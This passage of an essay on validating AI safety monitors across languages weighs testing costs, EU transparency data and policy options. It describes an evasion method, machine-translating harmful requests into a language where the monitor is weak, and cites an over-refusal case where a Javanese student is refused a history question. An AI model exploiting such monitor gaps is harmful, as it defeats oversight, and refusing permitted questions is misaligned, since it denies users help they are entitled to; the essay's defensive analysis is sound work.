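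Whether preventing those 31 extra misses is worth $14,300 depends on how much harm each one does. If each miss does $1 of harm, resetting the threshold takes well over a year to repay the cost of the test. At $100 it takes five days, ignoring the extra false alarms that a lower threshold would cause. Most missed messages probably do no harm and a few could do a great deal, so the average harm is very uncertain. That average affects the decision more than the price of translation does.

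False alarms also harm users. Lucas and colleagues describe a Javanese-speaking student who asks about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966 and gets a refusal, while an English speaker who asks the same question gets a helpful answer. They attribute this to GPT-5, but they cite a 2024 study that, by their own later account, tested GPT-4. The example is therefore weak evidence about current models, but it shows how a false refusal can keep a student from learning about an important part of Indonesia's history. An operator with no support staff who read Javanese is also unlikely to hear about such refusals.

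### An attacker can choose the language

Operators naturally test the languages with the most users first. This makes sense for accidental harm and false alarms, which both grow with the number of messages, but less sense for deliberate misuse.

Suppose a monitor detects 90% of harmful requests in 99 languages and 40% in the hundredth, which has 0.01% of the traffic. The average detection rate, weighted by traffic, is 89.995%, but an attacker who knows about the weak language faces a rate of 40%. The attacker doesn't need to speak that language, since Lucas and colleagues point out that ordinary translation tools are enough. The 2023 attack on GPT-4 worked this way.

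The attacker still needs a useful answer, and models often give vague or confused ones in their weakest languages. The best language for an attack is therefore one in which the model performs well but the monitor does not. As models improve in low-resource languages, more languages will fit that description unless monitors improve too.

Testing for this kind of attack is cheaper than testing for everyday use. The attacker will probably use machine translation, so machine-translated harmful prompts represent the attack fairly well, including the translation errors. At almost no cost, a developer can translate 246 harmful prompts into every language the translation system supports and look for sharp drops in detection. Some drops will occur because the translated prompts are no longer harmful, so a speaker should check the translations in the languages with the largest drops. This test cannot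 measure false alarms, and it will miss attacks by native speakers who use slang or local references.

An attacker can pick an untested language no matter how many languages an operator has tested, so the operator needs a default for untested languages, such as translating each message into English and running the filter on both the original and the translation. The operator could also watch for sudden growth in traffic in a small language, which might be the first sign that attackers have found a weakness in that language.

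### Four policies compared

The table applies the middle estimates to four policies for a developer with users in 100 languages. The costs are for running the strict test in the chosen languages or, where the policy is translation, for translating a year of live traffic at 10 million non-English messages a day.

| Policy | Cost | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Test in English only | No extra cost | Unknown error rates in 99 languages |
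| Translate everything into English | $110,000 to $1.3 million a year | Harm lost or softened in translation |
| Test one language in each of 15 families | $215,000 | Failures in the 85 untested languages |
| Test 30 languages fully, screen the other 70 | $430,000, plus $14,300 for each language that fails the screen | False alarms in the smaller languages |

English-only testing is defensible for a product that has almost no users in other languages or has another reliable check behind the monitor. For a chatbot open to the world, it leaves the operator not knowing how well the monitor works in other languages, and attackers can test those languages themselves.

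Translation covers many languages at once, including some where the developer has no test data. But its error rates in low-resource languages are unknown, so the operator would still have to test it. It also does not help with refusals, probes or confidence scores unless the main model receives the translation too.

The earlier results on pooling give little support for testing by language family as a way to reduce costs. A developer would have to test several languages in each family to learn whether the family is a useful group for its monitor, which would remove much of the saving.

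The fourth policy is the best for most global products. It spends the most on languages with many users, and its cheap screen covers the smaller languages an attacker might choose. If 10 of the 70 smaller languages failed the screen, testing them fully would bring the total to about $574,000, or 40% of the cost of fully testing all 100. The cutoff for full testing should depend on what the product does as well as how many people use it. A chatbot that gives medical advice in Khmer needs a full test in Khmer even with traffic too low to require one for a recipe assistant.

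### The case against checking every language

Some recent models may not need per-language validation. The MultiJail rerun showed little or no language gap in most frontier models. Burkert and colleagues also find that the gap in translation quality between high- and low-resource languages has narrowed with successive model releases. A developer could reasonably argue that spending $1.4 million on validation would mostly confirm that its monitors work. This argument is stronger for refusals than for guards and probes, which can fail even when the model behind them understands the language well.

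Money spent on testing monitors also can't be spent on fixing them. Lucas and colleagues report that reward models, which score responses during safety training, choose the better response only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages, which is no better than chance. They want developers to build safety into the earliest stage of training and to let affected communities help define harm. If a developer already knows that its guard barely separates harmful from harmless prompts in Hausa, measuring the failure precisely adds little, and the Hausa speakers hired for testing would be more useful writing training data. But the developer still needs at least a small test to discover the failure, and another afterwards to see whether the new data helped.

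A legal duty to test every supported language could also lead developers to support fewer of them. The strict test costs less than a cent per user in a language with 5 million users but nearly $3 per user in one with 5,000, so the cheapest way to comply might be to take the smaller language off the official list. Honest users would then lose whatever support they had, but the model would probably still answer in that language, so attackers could still use it. A rule could reduce this risk by covering the languages people actually use, with lighter tests for those with few users, but the developer would then have to identify the language of each message.

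More accurate monitors can also harm the people they monitor. Lucas and colleagues count at least 22 countries that require automated content moderation, and warn that governments can use the same systems for censorship. A filter that works accurately in a minority language can help a government silence that language's speakers. This risk is a better reason to let speakers help decide what a monitor should flag, and to publish those rules, than to leave the monitor inaccurate.

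### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act governs how online services in the EU handle illegal and harmful content. The European Commission says that every service covered by the Act must report at least once a year on its moderation, including the accuracy and error rate of its automated systems. Article 42(2)(c) also requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give the accuracy figures "broken down by each official language of the Member States" (quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). These services report twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

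Until recently each company chose its own measure. In Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers January to June 2025, the measure is the automation overturn rate, the share of posts removed automatically that Facebook later restored:

| Language | Overturn rate |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| German | 18.5% |
| French | 15.7% |
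| English | 10.7% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| Estonian | 6.4% |
| Irish | 6.3% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

The rates do not follow the amount of text in each language. Maltese and Irish, two of the smallest official languages, are near opposite ends of the range, and Spanish has more than three times the rate of Estonian.

The overturn rate is close to the share of alarms that are wrong, so it varies with the base rate of violations even if the filter works equally well in every language. It also depends on how many mistakes are discovered. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU during those six months and received 2.3 million complaints about removals, so fewer than one removal in ten drew a complaint. A low rate in Irish could mean that the filter works well or that few people complained. Meta calls the rate only a rough indicator, because some restored posts were not errors and some errors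 are never restored. The rate also doesn't measure how many harmful posts the filter missed.

Standard templates took effect in July 2025, and they ask for accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the detection rate) in all 24 official EU languages. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports from eight large platforms:

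- Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages.
- LinkedIn gave figures for 22 languages, although its interface supports only 15 of the EU's languages. (Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe LinkedIn as having reported by country.)
- X gave figures for 7 languages.
- Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead.
- Pinterest gave no breakdown at all.

Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts, so it used countries as a substitute. Countries are a poor substitute because a national figure can hide differences between languages, such as Dutch and French in Belgium or Estonian and Russian in Estonia.

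The platforms also reported these overall figures:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube, adverts | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 1.00, yet by its own figures its systems missed nearly half of the violations. This is possible because violations are rare. If 4 posts in 1,000 break the rules, a filter that flags nothing is right 99.6% of the time, which also rounds to 1.00. Accuracy by language is therefore almost useless for judging a monitor, and the requirement to report recall as well is the more valuable part of the new templates.

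Even recall is hard to compare. YouTube's recall of 0.0015 would mean its automated systems caught about one violation in 700, which suggests YouTube calculated it differently from the others. TikTok reported 99.1% accuracy for its automated moderation of videos and adverts in 2024, according to Euronews (2024), and 91.8% under the new template. Different definitions could account for much of that drop. The companies also compute these numbers themselves. Trujillo and colleagues found large contradictions between the platforms' reports and their records of individual decisions in a public EU database.

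### Chatbots and the Digital Services Act

The Act was written for platforms that host other people's posts, but it now covers at least one chatbot. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, including assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and users' mental well-being.

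It is less clear whether OpenAI will have to publish error rates by language for ChatGPT's safety monitors. Stan (2026) says in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the part that converses. The reporting duty might therefore apply to a filter on search results but not to a refusal in ordinary conversation. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many open questions to be settled only as the Commission begins supervising the service.

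Even read broadly, the duty would not cover most of the languages in the earlier sections. It applies to the official languages of EU countries, so it covers Maltese and Irish but not Amharic, Yoruba, Bengali or Telugu, even when people in the EU use them.

### The AI Act and developers' own practice

The EU's AI Act has no counterpart to Article 42(2)(c) of the Digital Services Act. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 10 requires data suited to the geographical and behavioural setting of use, and Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy. A regulator could reasonably read the two together as requiring tests in the users' language. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally classed as high-risk.

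The 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models calls for signatories to assess four particular risks from the most capable models: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these risks is defined by language, but a careful developer would still test the relevant safeguards in several languages, since someone seeking help with a weapon can translate the request.

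Developers publish little evidence of how well their monitors work in each language. As earlier sections described, few system reports cover attack tests in more than one language, the main published results for Google's probes and Nvidia's guard are not split by language, and most of the languages Alibaba lists for Qwen3Guard probably had little safety training data. A claim that a monitor "supports" a language may therefore mean only that the underlying model can read it. A buyer should ask for the detection rate and false alarm rate in that language, and how many prompts each was measured on.
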